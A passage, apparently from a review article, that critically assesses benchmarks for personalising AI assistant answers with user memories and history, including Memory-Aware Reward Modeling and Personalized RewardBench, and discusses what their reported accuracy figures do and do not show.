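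The first step tests inference fairly directly, though it concerns facts about people as well as preferences. The last step tests only how well models use information they have been given. Its annotators were not the users, and their ratings correlated with one another at only about 0.33, so the 54.6 per cent figure is weak evidence of what the users themselves would have preferred.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* avoids this problem, because 87 people judged answers to their own questions, based on their own memories. When the model had ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer that used their memories 38.7 per cent of the time and the answer without them 41.9 per cent, and saw no difference in the rest. When the model was instructed to personalise whenever possible, the figures were 34.6 and 49.3 per cent. These questions are not typical, because the researchers had selected pairs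 in which the memories made a substantial difference to the answer.

The average combines very different results for different models. People preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memories to those without by 48.1 to 36.5 per cent, and GPT-5.2's by 44.1 to 34.9. But they preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without memories, by 59.5 to 30.7. Evidently, the memories contained something useful, but the benefit depended on how the model used it.

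General rules predicted fairly well whether people liked the personalised answer. The researchers trained a simple model on features such as unwarranted personal assumptions, using the same weights for everyone. Where people had strong preferences, the model correctly predicted 72.8 per cent of the choices made by participants not in its training data, compared with 59.6 per cent for a language-model judge. Much of what makes a personalised answer good or bad therefore seems to be the same for most people.

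### A benchmark on which ignoring the user does well

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 real questions, each from a different user and each with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these criteria and another that avoided them. A reward model had to pick the answer that met the criteria.

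The best score in any of the benchmark's three domains, 75.9 per cent, came from a model that had no information about the user. Ma and colleagues explain that personal criteria often overlap with what makes an answer good for anyone. Differences in general quality may also have helped the model, because human raters gave the preferred answers 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected answers 4.3 to 4.6. A score in the seventies on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a model inferred individual preferences, since a model can reach it by predicting well what people prefer on average.

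Adding up to ten of the user's past questions to the prompt lowered the accuracy of ordinary reward models. When a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria, accuracy returned to its original level and often exceeded it. This is some evidence that a person's history helps to predict what they want. The evidence would be stronger with a control that used a different user's questions on the same topics.

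When Gemini 3 Flash received the user's actual criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8 and 99.1 per cent. Ma and colleagues treat the gap of more than 20 points as room for better personalisation. But an assistant in use would have only the user's history, and some of the criteria may apply only to the new question, so the history would not reveal them. The highest accuracy possible from the history alone could therefore be much lower than 98 per cent, and estimating it would require people or models to predict the criteria from that history.
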